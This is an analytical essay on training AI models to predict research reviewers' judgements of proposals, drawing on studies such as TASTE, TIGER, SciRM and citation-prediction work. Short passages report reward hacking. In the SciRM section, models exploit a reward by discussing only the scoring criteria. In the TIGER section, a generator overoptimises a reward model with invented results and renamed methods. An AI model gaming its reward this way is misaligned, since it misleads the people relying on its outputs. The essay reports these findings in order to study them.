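IDEA was built for questions with factual answers, and its guide excludes value judgements. Whether a proposal deserves money is partly a value judgement, so the trial results may not apply to proposals. The order of steps still makes sense, because if reviewers talk before writing down their marks, the funder can't distinguish agreement from deference. The simulated NIH panels showed that a panel can reach a lot of agreement that no other panel shares. Many funders already collect individual assessments first. *Peer Review of Grant Applications* looked at 14 calls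 for proposals, and in all of them reviewers assessed the applications before a committee discussed them.

The protocol also records confidence. For a quantity, an expert gives a low value, a high value, a best guess, and how sure she is that the truth lies between the low and high values. If she says 70 percent on ten similar questions, the truth should fall inside her range about seven times, so the organisers can check whether her confidence is accurate. A reviewer can also say how sure she is of a mark, but there is no true mark to compare it with. The funder can only check whether her confident marks match other reviewers' marks more often than her less confident ones do.

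### Many proposals once, or a few several times

The funder's 240 readings are usually more useful for training a model if each one covers a different proposal. Suppose the funder wants to estimate how much some feature, such as pilot data, raises reviewers' opinion of a proposal. If it has N readings and gives each proposal k of them, it covers N/k proposals. Let u be the variance in quality between proposals that the feature doesn't explain, and e the variance of the error in one reading. The variance of the funder's estimate is then proportional to (u + e/k) ÷ (N/k), which equals (ku + e)/N and is smallest when k is 1.

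If one reading has a reliability of 0.36 and the feature explains little, u is about 0.36 and e is 0.64. Reading each proposal three times makes the variance 1.72 times as large, so the funder learns only as much from the 240 readings as it would from 140 proposals read once each.

The funder still needs some repeated readings, because it can't measure reliability without them and testing a model against single marks understates how good it is. It might have experts read 180 proposals once and 20 three times, with the same reviewer doing some of the repeat readings a few weeks later. Twenty proposals would give only a rough estimate of reliability, but a rough estimate is much better than none.

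Fatigue limits how many questions each expert can answer. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 in a day of face-to-face work. If time is short, they suggest recruiting more experts and dividing the questions among groups, but a funder with only four trusted reviewers can't do that.

### The TASTE study

Baig and colleagues combined scores, recorded confidence and paired discussion in *TASTE*. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, such as why defences that do well in tests still fail against new attacks. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each of the final 45 questions. Several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of under 300 words each.

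Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Few funders would call them senior reviewers. They were told to imagine they were mentors choosing projects for the fellowship. For each question, four of the researchers judged the three proposals. They gave each proposal an overall mark, plus less important marks for its research direction and approach, and recorded weak, medium or strong confidence for the set. On the scale, 1 meant typical output from a language model, 3 an idea from a research fellow and 5 an idea from an experienced full-time researcher.

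Working alone, each researcher had 90 minutes to mark the proposals for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs for an hour and revised their marks privately. At that pace, the whole exercise took about 90 researcher-hours.

To measure agreement, the team compared one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Random choices would agree 50 percent of the time.

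| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The researchers barely agreed at first, perhaps partly because the automated selection had already removed the worst proposals. The rise in agreement from 53 to 68 percent that Baig and colleagues highlight required both discussion and the confidence filter. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and the filter alone raised it only to 59 percent. Averaging the two partners' marks from before the discussion gave 57 percent, so discussion seems to do more than pool opinions.

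It is less clear whether discussion improved the researchers' judgement or their confidence ratings. A researcher whose partner agrees with her will probably feel surer. If so, a rating of "strong confidence" partly reflects the fact that two people already agreed.

The 68 percent also comes from only 58 comparisons. One researcher made 30 of them, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59 to 62 percent. Six others made the remaining 28, with about 75 percent agreement, and some of them made only two or three. The other three researchers never reported strong confidence after discussion.

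A side experiment suggests that judgements can be unreliable without these safeguards. The team asked researchers to compare paraphrased human-written proposals with ones from the same kind of model pipeline, but did not record confidence or hold discussions. Each kind of proposal won about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result is almost no evidence of which proposals were better.

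### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
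| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, missing knowledge, confusing text and unclear fit with the question make up 37 percent. More time, clearer proposals or a short conversation could fix many of these problems, and teaching them to a model has no benefit.

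Differences over facts and priorities make up 44 percent of the disagreements, and they often remain after discussion. In one case, a researcher favoured a simple first study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a proposal inspired by research on jailbroken models that lie. After discussion, both kept their rankings, though the first researcher changed her scores to make the two proposals equal. An organisation that averages their opinions or discards the pair of proposals loses the information that one of them values groundwork and the other novelty.

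Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialities, to reduce disagreements over facts. This is sensible but may not raise agreement much, because specialists at the Norwegian funders disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

### What the filter threw away

To build the final benchmark, the team took pairs of proposals that the same researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and had marked at least two points apart. The two proposals in a pair could come from different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs covering 50 of the 135 proposals.

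Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. For many pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussions had marked both proposals, so the team drew a mark for each proposal from the researchers who had marked it, and checked which was higher. In their summary, Baig and colleagues report 83 percent agreement on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had marked both. The 77 percent depends somewhat on which pairs the cap removed, since choosing them at random gave estimates from 70 to 82 percent. Without the four most frequent proposals, the estimate falls to about 70 percent on the 52 remaining pairs.

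The wide gap in marks accounted for much of the agreement. Among confident judgements on proposals for the same question, requiring a gap of two points raised agreement from 68 to 83 percent, but only 18 comparisons met that condition.

This filtering makes sense for a test, since labels that other experts reject are a poor standard for grading a model. But it removes close calls, which are the decisions a funder most needs help with near its cut-off. It also tends to remove proposals that divide experts, including any that are unconventional and excellent. A model could do well on the 92 pairs and still be useless for choosing between two decent proposals. The 77 percent is also a poor guide to how well these researchers would agree on an ordinary set of proposals. The unfiltered 53 percent is probably closer.

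Of the 92 remaining labels, one researcher supplied 38 and another supplied 27, so two people's preferences account for about 70 percent of the benchmark. Four of the ten researchers supplied none. The others helped check the labels, which offers some protection against one person's unusual preferences.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the same instructions as the researchers and asked them to predict which proposal in each pair a particular researcher had preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best at 60 percent, followed by Kimi K3 at 59 and Grok 4.5 at 58. Most were close to 50, including strong general models such as Opus 5 (51 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48 percent).

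With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of models is unreliable. If 19 models had guessed independently at random, the best would have scored about 60 percent on average. Better evidence that Fable 5 was not guessing is that its accuracy rose with reasoning effort, from 48 percent at the lowest setting to 60 at the highest, and from 46 to 58 when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. On the 52 pairs without the most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62 percent and the human figure was 70, a gap of 8 points instead of 17.

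Small changes in wording affected the results about as much as switching models did. When the team asked for the model's own opinion instead of a prediction about a researcher, Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 percent. When it added examples of the researchers' past judgements, Kimi K3's score rose to 66 percent but Opus 5's fell to 41. Judging by their explanations, the models seem to have used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a given researcher liked.

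Some models' answers also depended on the order of the proposals. Swapping the two proposals changed the most sensitive model's stated probability by an average of 25 percentage points. Fable 5's changed by about 4 points, no more than when it answered the same question twice. The team averaged over both orders, but models whose answers changed more still tended to score lower.

The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question that prompted it. Judges were told that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should concentrate on the ideas. Yet when two proposals shared a question, 42 percent of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Fable 5 was 69 percent accurate on the 74 pairs with different questions, but only 31 percent accurate on the 18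 pairs with a shared one. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, but Fable 5 still reached only 47 percent.

The same five models chose proposals on different grounds from the researchers. The models also rated separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. They mostly preferred the one they rated more important, and novelty had little effect on their choices. The researchers' preferences correlated only weakly with the models' importance ratings (0.07 to 0.23) and more strongly with their novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51). The models could apparently detect novelty that the researchers liked but gave it almost no weight, which suggests that training on the researchers' judgements might help.

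Readers of the online announcement objected that it was unfair to compare the models with humans, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. The team replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a staged conversation, so varying its reasoning effort was the more principled test. They conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. They also pointed out that each label still came from only two people, who each worked for less than an hour.

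The reply works better for Fable 5, which improved with more effort, than for the models that did not. A partner can also point out a paper the other person hasn't read, which extra thinking can't do. However, nobody knows how a researcher working alone would do on these 92 pairs. The 53 percent for solo judgements isn't a substitute, because it includes the close calls that the benchmark left out. A few new researchers could settle this by reading and judging the pairs alone, at six minutes a proposal.

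## Training a model on the reviewers' own ratings

The best general-purpose model in *TASTE* predicted the researchers' preferences only 60 percent of the time, and adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help. An organisation with a few hundred judgements can train a model on them instead. Psychologists were doing this by the 1960s using only a weighted sum, and their work explains how a model trained on an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert.

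### Replacing an expert with a formula

*Judgmental bootstrapping* means fitting a formula to an expert's past verdicts and using the formula in her place. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated way of resampling data.) The expert judges a set of cases, each described by the same few numbers, which psychologists call cues. For a grant application, the cues might be the applicant's publication count, the number of pilot studies and the budget. A linear regression finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce her verdicts. This requires no data on how the cases turned out, so a funder can use the method without waiting years for results.

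Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. They looked at 861 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, using 11 of the questionnaire's scale scores as inputs. When he checked both against the patients' actual diagnoses, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was fitted to for 25 of the 29 psychologists.

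The gains were small. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas. But the gains held up on new cases. When Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the patients, about 86, and tested it on the rest, the formula still did better than the psychologist in 72 percent of the comparisons.

### Why a copy can beat the original

A formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, so it has none of an expert's occasion noise. The *lens model*, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates this inconsistency from the expert's knowledge. Its equation is:

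rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Symbol | Meaning | Average in Goldberg's study |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Correlation between the expert's judgements and the true outcomes | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the expert's judgements | 0.77 |
| G | Correlation between those two weighted sums, which is high if the expert's weights are about right | 0.68 |
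| C | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The formula applies the expert's weights without error and knows nothing else, so its correlation with the outcomes is simply G Rₑ. Subtracting the expert's own accuracy gives the formula's advantage:

G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the accuracy the expert loses by departing from her own weights, and the second is the accuracy she gains when those departures are well founded. With Goldberg's averages, the terms are about 0.07 and 0.05, and the formula is more accurate by 0.03 when the difference is calculated before rounding. With C above about 0.13 and everything else the same, the psychologists would have been more accurate than the formula.

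Rₛ, often called consistency, also falls when an expert consistently uses a good rule that a weighted sum can't express. Suppose a reviewer marks a proposal down because its control group can't answer its question. If no cue records that flaw, her insight ends up in the regression's error term along with the noise. Goldberg's psychologists saw only the questionnaire scores, so the formulas fitted to their judgements could miss only unusual ways of combining those scores. A reviewer sees a twelve-page proposal, and a short list of cues would leave out much more of the information she uses.

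Copying is also less useful when the judgements are already averages, because averaging cancels most of the inconsistency. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to that average. The average rating also did better than the typical formula fitted to a single psychologist, but it required all 29 people to judge every case. A funder that trains a model on single readings of many proposals gets some of the same benefit, because the errors in the readings tend to cancel when the regression estimates its weights.

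Accuracy depended more on which psychologist was copied than on whether a formula replaced her. The most accurate formula reached 0.43 and the least accurate 0.16. Without the diagnoses, Goldberg could not reliably tell the accurate formulas from the inaccurate ones. A psychologist's predictability was unrelated to her accuracy, and those who disagreed with the group produced some of the best formulas and some of the worst. A funder likewise cannot reliably tell which reviewers to copy without knowing how the proposals turned out.

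### How often the formula wins

The broadest evidence comes from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper that pools lens-model statistics from 78 papers and 259 judgement tasks. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks. The average correlation with the outcome was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only tests on new cases can establish how accurate such formulas are.

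Most of these tasks were laboratory exercises, many with only two or three cues. The formula's advantage was larger when the experimenters supplied the values of the cues than when people had to work them out, and it was larger over less experienced judges. Both findings suggest a smaller advantage over senior reviewers, who are experienced and have to judge for themselves how novel or feasible a proposal is. In tasks with experts, C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, so the experts apparently knew useful things that the formulas left out. But the advantage was also larger when people had no chance to learn the task by practice, and grant reviewers rarely find out how their choices turned out.

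*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analysed 35 studies closer to real decisions and excluded any that gave people feedback. It also found that formulas usually do better than people, but it found no clear difference between experts and novices. Formulas had a larger advantage when the outcome was objective, such as a share price, than when it was a test score or another person's opinion. The value of research is closer to an opinion than to a share price. People beat their formulas in several studies, including one in which managers predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed.

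*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* points out that measurement error can hide part of a formula's advantage. The way the cues are scaled can hide it too. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The loan officers were right 74 percent of the time, and the formulas fitted to their predictions were right 72 percent of the time. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72 percent of the formulas were more accurate than the loan officers they were based on.

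### Did the formula learn anything from the expert?

A formula can predict outcomes better than an expert without having captured much of her judgement. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes his 1971 study, which compared several ways of predicting how well psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon would do. Faculty members later rated 111 admitted students from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings had a correlation 0.06 higher, according to Kaufmann and Wittmann's table.

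But a formula that didn't use the committee's judgements did better still. Dawes put each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college on a common scale and weighted them equally. The total correlated at 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. When the weights were fitted to those ratings instead, the correlation on new students was only 0.38, probably because the sample was too small to estimate the weights well.

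The committee may have been better than its correlation of 0.19 suggests. Its rating scale changed from year to year, so that figure comes from only 23 students, and the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.6. All the students had been admitted, so restriction of range probably lowered the correlation.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even formulas with random weights beat human judges, as long as each weight has the right sign. If so, a model's beating an expert is weak evidence that it has learned her taste. A better test is whether a model trained on her judgements predicts them better than a model trained on someone else's.

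Dawes thought experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the recorded features did. This is an argument for asking reviewers to mark separate criteria and combining the marks with a formula. However, the regression was fitted to survival times, and the criterion marks in the Canadian grant data were very noisy.

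A small set of judgements also limits how many cues a formula can use. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights on new cases. By that rule, the hypothetical funder could use 12 to 16 cues with its 240 readings, but only three or four if it fitted a separate formula to each reviewer's 60 readings.

### How a reward model learns from ratings

A modern reward model takes the text of a proposal as its input, so nobody has to choose the cues. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on each of five raters' ratings, then used the reward models' scores to train a model that writes research ideas.

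The study started with 400 requests for ideas that people had submitted to Hypogenic AI, an online service, on subjects from machine learning to the humanities. Five language models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote one idea per request, for a total of 2,000. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it, without knowing which model had written it. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also scored each idea from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, including novelty, significance and feasibility. Each model's overall rating of an idea was the sum of its seven scores.

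Each reward model began as a copy of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues added a final layer that outputs a number instead of text. They left most of the original parameters unchanged and trained this layer together with a small set of extra parameters, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model.

The main part of training is a *ranking loss*, a penalty for putting the five ideas for one request in the wrong order. Suppose a researcher rates them 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1. The method divides each rating by 0.5, exponentiates the result and scales the five values to add up to one, giving target shares of about 85, 12, 1.6, 1.6 and 0.2 percent. It converts the reward model's five scores into shares in the same way. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares, which is smallest when they match. Training adjusts the parameters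 to reduce this loss over many requests.

The same method works for pairwise comparisons. If a reviewer said only that she preferred idea A to idea B, the target shares would be 100 and 0 percent, and the loss would be −log σ((s_A − s_B)/0.5), where s_A and s_B are the model's scores for the two ideas and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Gu and colleagues therefore added a second, smaller penalty for scores that differ from the actual ratings. Without this penalty, the model could rank ideas for the same request, but its scores would have no fixed meaning.

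They trained on 320 requests and kept the other 80 for validation, keeping the five ideas for each request together. If they had split the ideas at random, the model could have trained on four ideas for a request and been tested on the fifth. It might then have done well by learning what the rater liked on that topic, which would not help with new topics. A funder should likewise keep all the proposals for one call, or near-duplicates from one applicant, on the same side of the split.

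After training, Gu and colleagues *froze* each reward model, keeping its parameters fixed while it scored new ideas. Freezing keeps the scores comparable and takes no more of the researcher's time, but a frozen model can't adapt to ideas unlike those she rated.

### How much taste is personal?

Gu and colleagues tested each model on all five raters to see whether it had learned individual preferences. They took pairs of ideas for the same request where a rater had ranked one above the other, and counted how often each model put them in the same order as the rater. Guessing would match the rater 50 percent of the time.

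| Rater whose preferences the model predicts | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini | 83.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

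The model trained on a rater's own ratings always predicted that rater's preferences best, but often by a small margin. Gu and colleagues highlight gaps of 9.0 points for Haiku and 8.4 for Gemini, both measured against the model trained on Terra's ratings. On Haiku's ratings, the model trained on Haiku beat the one trained on Gemini by only 1.0 point, and on Gemini's ratings, the model trained on Gemini beat the one trained on Haiku by only 0.6.

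The two PhD researchers also had similar preferences. A model trained on PhD 2's ratings predicted PhD 1's preferences only 1.9 points less accurately than a model trained on PhD 1's own ratings. In the other direction, the gap was 5.3 points. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and training on the other person's ratings achieved 93 percent of the improvement over guessing that training on their own ratings did for PhD 1, and 82 percent for PhD 2. Most of what the models learned therefore seems to be common to both researchers, with a smaller part specific to each that is clearer for PhD 2.

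Even these small gaps may be overstated. Gu and colleagues decided when to stop training each model by checking how well it predicted its own rater's ratings on the same 80 requests used in the table. This gives each model a slight advantage in predicting that rater's ratings. The margins of error they report for other comparisons are about three points either way, so a gap of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance.

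The two people may share something other than research taste. They rated how much they liked ideas from five writers, and both may have preferred a plainer or more detailed style, which a model can detect easily. They may also have had similar training, since the raters in an earlier pilot were two PhD students from the team's own laboratory. Two people are too few to show how far any of this applies to other researchers. A panel of ten from different laboratories would be much more informative.

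LLM ratings were a poor substitute for human ones. Reward models trained on them correctly predicted the PhD researchers' preferences 45.8 to 67.1 percent of the time, so the worst did no better than guessing. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because these models also received a literature review with each idea, while those trained on human ratings did not. The LLMs were also told to judge the contribution and ignore persuasive wording, whereas the people said how much they liked each idea.

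One asymmetry suggests these differences mattered. The model trained on PhD 1's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences 71.7 percent of the time, but the model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted PhD 1's preferences only 54.4 percent of the time. If the table measured only how similar two tastes are, the two figures should be closer. Noise in PhD 1's ratings would lower the second figure, though probably not by that much. Separating taste from format would require training all five models on the same inputs.

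The accuracy of 77 to 80 percent is high compared with *TASTE*, where two researchers working alone agreed on 53 percent of pairs. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, a model could reach 80 percent only if the rater's scores had a reliability of at least 0.65. The true minimum is lower, because leaving out tied pairs makes the test easier. This reliability also measures one person's consistency, which is usually higher than agreement between people. The ideas probably also varied more in quality, since some came from much weaker models, while *TASTE* had already filtered out its worst proposals.

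A funder would also struggle to collect this much data. *TASTE* allowed six minutes per proposal. At that rate, rating 2,000 ideas would take one person 200 hours, and the hypothetical funder's four reviewers have 120 hours in total. The ideas were also short descriptions rather than full proposals, so a model trained on them would have had few detailed methods to learn from.

### Using the scores to write new ideas

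Gu and colleagues then used each frozen reward model to train an idea generator based on Qwen3-8B. For each request, the generator writes eight ideas. The reward model scores each idea, and training makes the ideas with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The reward has three parts:

- **Taste:** the reward model's score for the idea, after another language model has rewritten it in neutral language so that salesmanship doesn't help.
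- **Quality:** five penalties from a separate quality judge, an ordinary Qwen3.8-27B that scores each idea from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each penalty ranges from 0 for a perfect score to 1 for the worst.
- **Form:** penalties of up to 2 each for the wrong format and for excessive length.

One request was for ideas on creating practice environments for language models that use tools. Before training, the generator proposed a broad framework for building changing environments with several agents. After training on Haiku's preferences, it proposed a controlled comparison between environments that enforce explicit rules and ones that leave the rules implicit. The reward model scored the first idea 3.27 out of 7 and the second 4.64. The second idea is easier to test, though it is less responsive to the request for new ways of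 making environments.

The reward model can score an idea higher without the rater liking it more, so Gu and colleagues also asked the raters directly. Each rater compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Terra preferred its own generator's idea in 46 of 76 pairs, Gemini in 52 and Haiku in 43. PhD 1 preferred it in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17.

Only Gemini's result is clearly better than chance. The two people together chose their generators' ideas in 36 of 60 pairs, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 8 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 is also a modest baseline for late 2026. Still, it is notable that an 8-billion-parameter model could roughly match it, because researchers can run a model that small on their own hardware and keep unpublished ideas private.

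The evidence for personal taste is stronger among the language models. On 30 requests, each LLM chose between an idea from its own generator and one from a generator trained for another LLM. The LLMs preferred their own generator's idea in 128 of 180 comparisons. Each LLM did so in most of its comparisons with each of the other two generators, so a difference in general quality can't explain the result. Only the three LLMs took part, so we don't know whether PhD 1 would prefer the generator trained for PhD 1 to the one trained for PhD 2.

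### What happens without the quality judge

Gu and colleagues also retrained Terra's generator with one part of the system removed at a time, and used Terra to compare each version's ideas with the full version's. The version without the quality judge lost 69 of 76 comparisons, the version without the taste score lost 51, and the version without neutral rewriting lost 45. The last of these results could be due to chance.

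Removing the quality judge did far more damage than removing the reward model trained on Terra's preferences. This is probably because a generator trained mainly to score well on a reward model finds ideas that score well for the wrong reasons, a problem called overoptimisation. The reward model was trained on ordinary ideas, so it had little chance to learn that invented results and renamed old methods are bad. The quality judge explicitly penalised these faults.

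The quality judge may also have had more influence on the reward, since its five penalties could subtract up to 5 points, while Terra's average taste score rose by only 0.57 during training. And the test used only one rater, a language model whose ratings may favour the same qualities as the quality judge, which is also a language model. Removing the quality judge might have lowered the PhD researchers' ratings less. Even so, a reward model that predicted three quarters of a rater's preferences was clearly not reliable enough to train on by itself.

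Choosing among the untrained model's ideas seems to have helped less than training. Terra preferred the trained generator's ideas to single ideas from the untrained Qwen3-8B in 60 of 76 pairs. Gu and colleagues also had the untrained model write eight ideas and used the reward model to pick the best. Terra preferred the trained generator's ideas to these picks in 60 of 76 pairs too. This suggests that the picks were little better than single ideas, although Terra never compared the two directly. The eight ideas may have been too similar for the choice to matter.

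### Giving the model a rubric instead

A reward model trained on one person's ratings needs new ratings if the organisation changes its priorities. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, offer an alternative, SciRM. Its prompt contains the text to assess, a written rubric for one criterion and an example for each possible score. The model writes out its reasoning and then a score. A user can change the criterion by rewriting the rubric.

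The researchers trained SciRM from Qwen2.5-7B, giving it the highest reward for the correct score and a smaller one for a valid but wrong score. A second version, SciRM-Ref, had a further stage of training in which it reviewed its own reasoning before giving a final score. It earned 1 point for correcting a wrong score and 0.5 for keeping a correct one, and lost 1 for changing a correct one. In early experiments, some models tried to exploit the reward by discussing only the scoring criteria, and some never finished their answers, so they added a penalty for very short and very long outputs.

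Both versions beat every other model in the comparison at judging how useful peer reviews are. Şahinuç and colleagues also report that their models beat comparable ones on tasks they weren't trained on, such as checking whether a revised paragraph followed instructions. All of these tasks test the evaluation of writing about research, so a model could do well on them without being able to identify which project is worth funding.

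A rubric also covers only what reviewers can put into words. Much of research taste may be hard to state, and the PhD researchers in *TIGER* did not have to explain their ratings. A funder could use a rubric for faults it can describe, such as a method that doesn't answer the question, and a reward model for preferences it can only show through examples. The *TIGER* generator combined the two similarly, and it did badly without the rubric-based judge.

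## Training on citations and editorial decisions instead

A funder with 240 readings has little to train a model on. Much larger records of judgement already exist, such as how often other researchers cited a paper and which journal accepted it. A funder can collect hundreds of thousands of these without taking up its senior reviewers' time.

The drawback is that the model learns a different target. Citations are a rough measure of how research turned out, and a journal's acceptance records what editors and referees thought of a finished paper. More data won't make either one equivalent to a senior reviewer's opinion of a proposal. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.22 between reviewers' scores and citations for rejected NeurIPS papers. At that correlation, a model that predicted citations perfectly would rank two random papers in the same order as the reviewers' scores only about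 57 percent of the time. The figure would probably be somewhat higher across all submissions, which vary more in quality.

### Predicting which paper gets more citations

The largest attempt is Tong, Li and colleagues' *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), first posted in March and expanded since. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and treat citations as the research community's judgement of that impact.

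They started with 2.1 million preprints from 2024 or earlier. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and the lead was at least 30 percent of that paper's citation count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them in physics.

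They then trained a model, Scientific Judge, by reinforcement learning. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training favours attempts that score above the average of the eight, as it did for Gu and colleagues' idea generator. Each attempt's weight is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. If three attempts are right, the average is 0.375, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. The model learns nothing from a pair if all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong.

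The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data, with wider gaps of at least 32 citations and 50 percent. The table compares the version built on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training for the task.

| Field | Training pairs | Qwen3-30B before training | Scientific Judge | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
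| Computer science | 75,530 | 73.4% | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics | 32,182 | 79.9% | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Physics | 598,426 | 64.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Other | 14,203 | 63.9% | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| All | 720,341 | 69.7% | 82.7% | 81.6% |

The overall 1.1-point lead is well within the margin of error for 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, the field closest to AI safety, and is older than the GPT-5.6 Sol that Baig and colleagues tested. The result is still useful to a funder that wants a small model it can run itself.

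The gains from training are harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. The score of the smallest model they trained rose from 5.3 to 61.9 percent, and much of that rise probably came from learning to give the same answer in both orders.

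### Newer papers, other fields and review scores

A model can also do well on old papers by remembering how they were later received. When asked about a 2010 paper on a technique in particle physics, Scientific Judge wrote that the technique "has become a standard tool", which nobody could have known from the abstract. The test on 904 pairs of papers from 2025 is therefore more convincing. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those pairs from 71.7 to 83.1 percent. Memory of the papers can't explain the gain on the 194 pairs from after the original model's release, where accuracy rose from 69.6 to 81.4 percent.

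The training carries over less well to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained a version on computer science alone, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4 to 70.9 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for the version trained on every field. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the fully trained model scored 70.6 percent, up from 65.0, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

The model seemed to do best on peer reviewers' scores. On 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, it picked the paper with the higher average score 88.5 percent of the time, up from 76.8 percent before training. But Tong and colleagues used only papers whose reviewers were confident and mostly agreed, and only the top and bottom 10 percent of those by score. The median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. If scores are bell-shaped, 88.5 percent on such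 pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the model's scores and the reviewers', or about 65 percent accuracy on pairs drawn at random. The 65 percent figure is a rough estimate, but it is a better guide to how the model would do on ordinary submissions.

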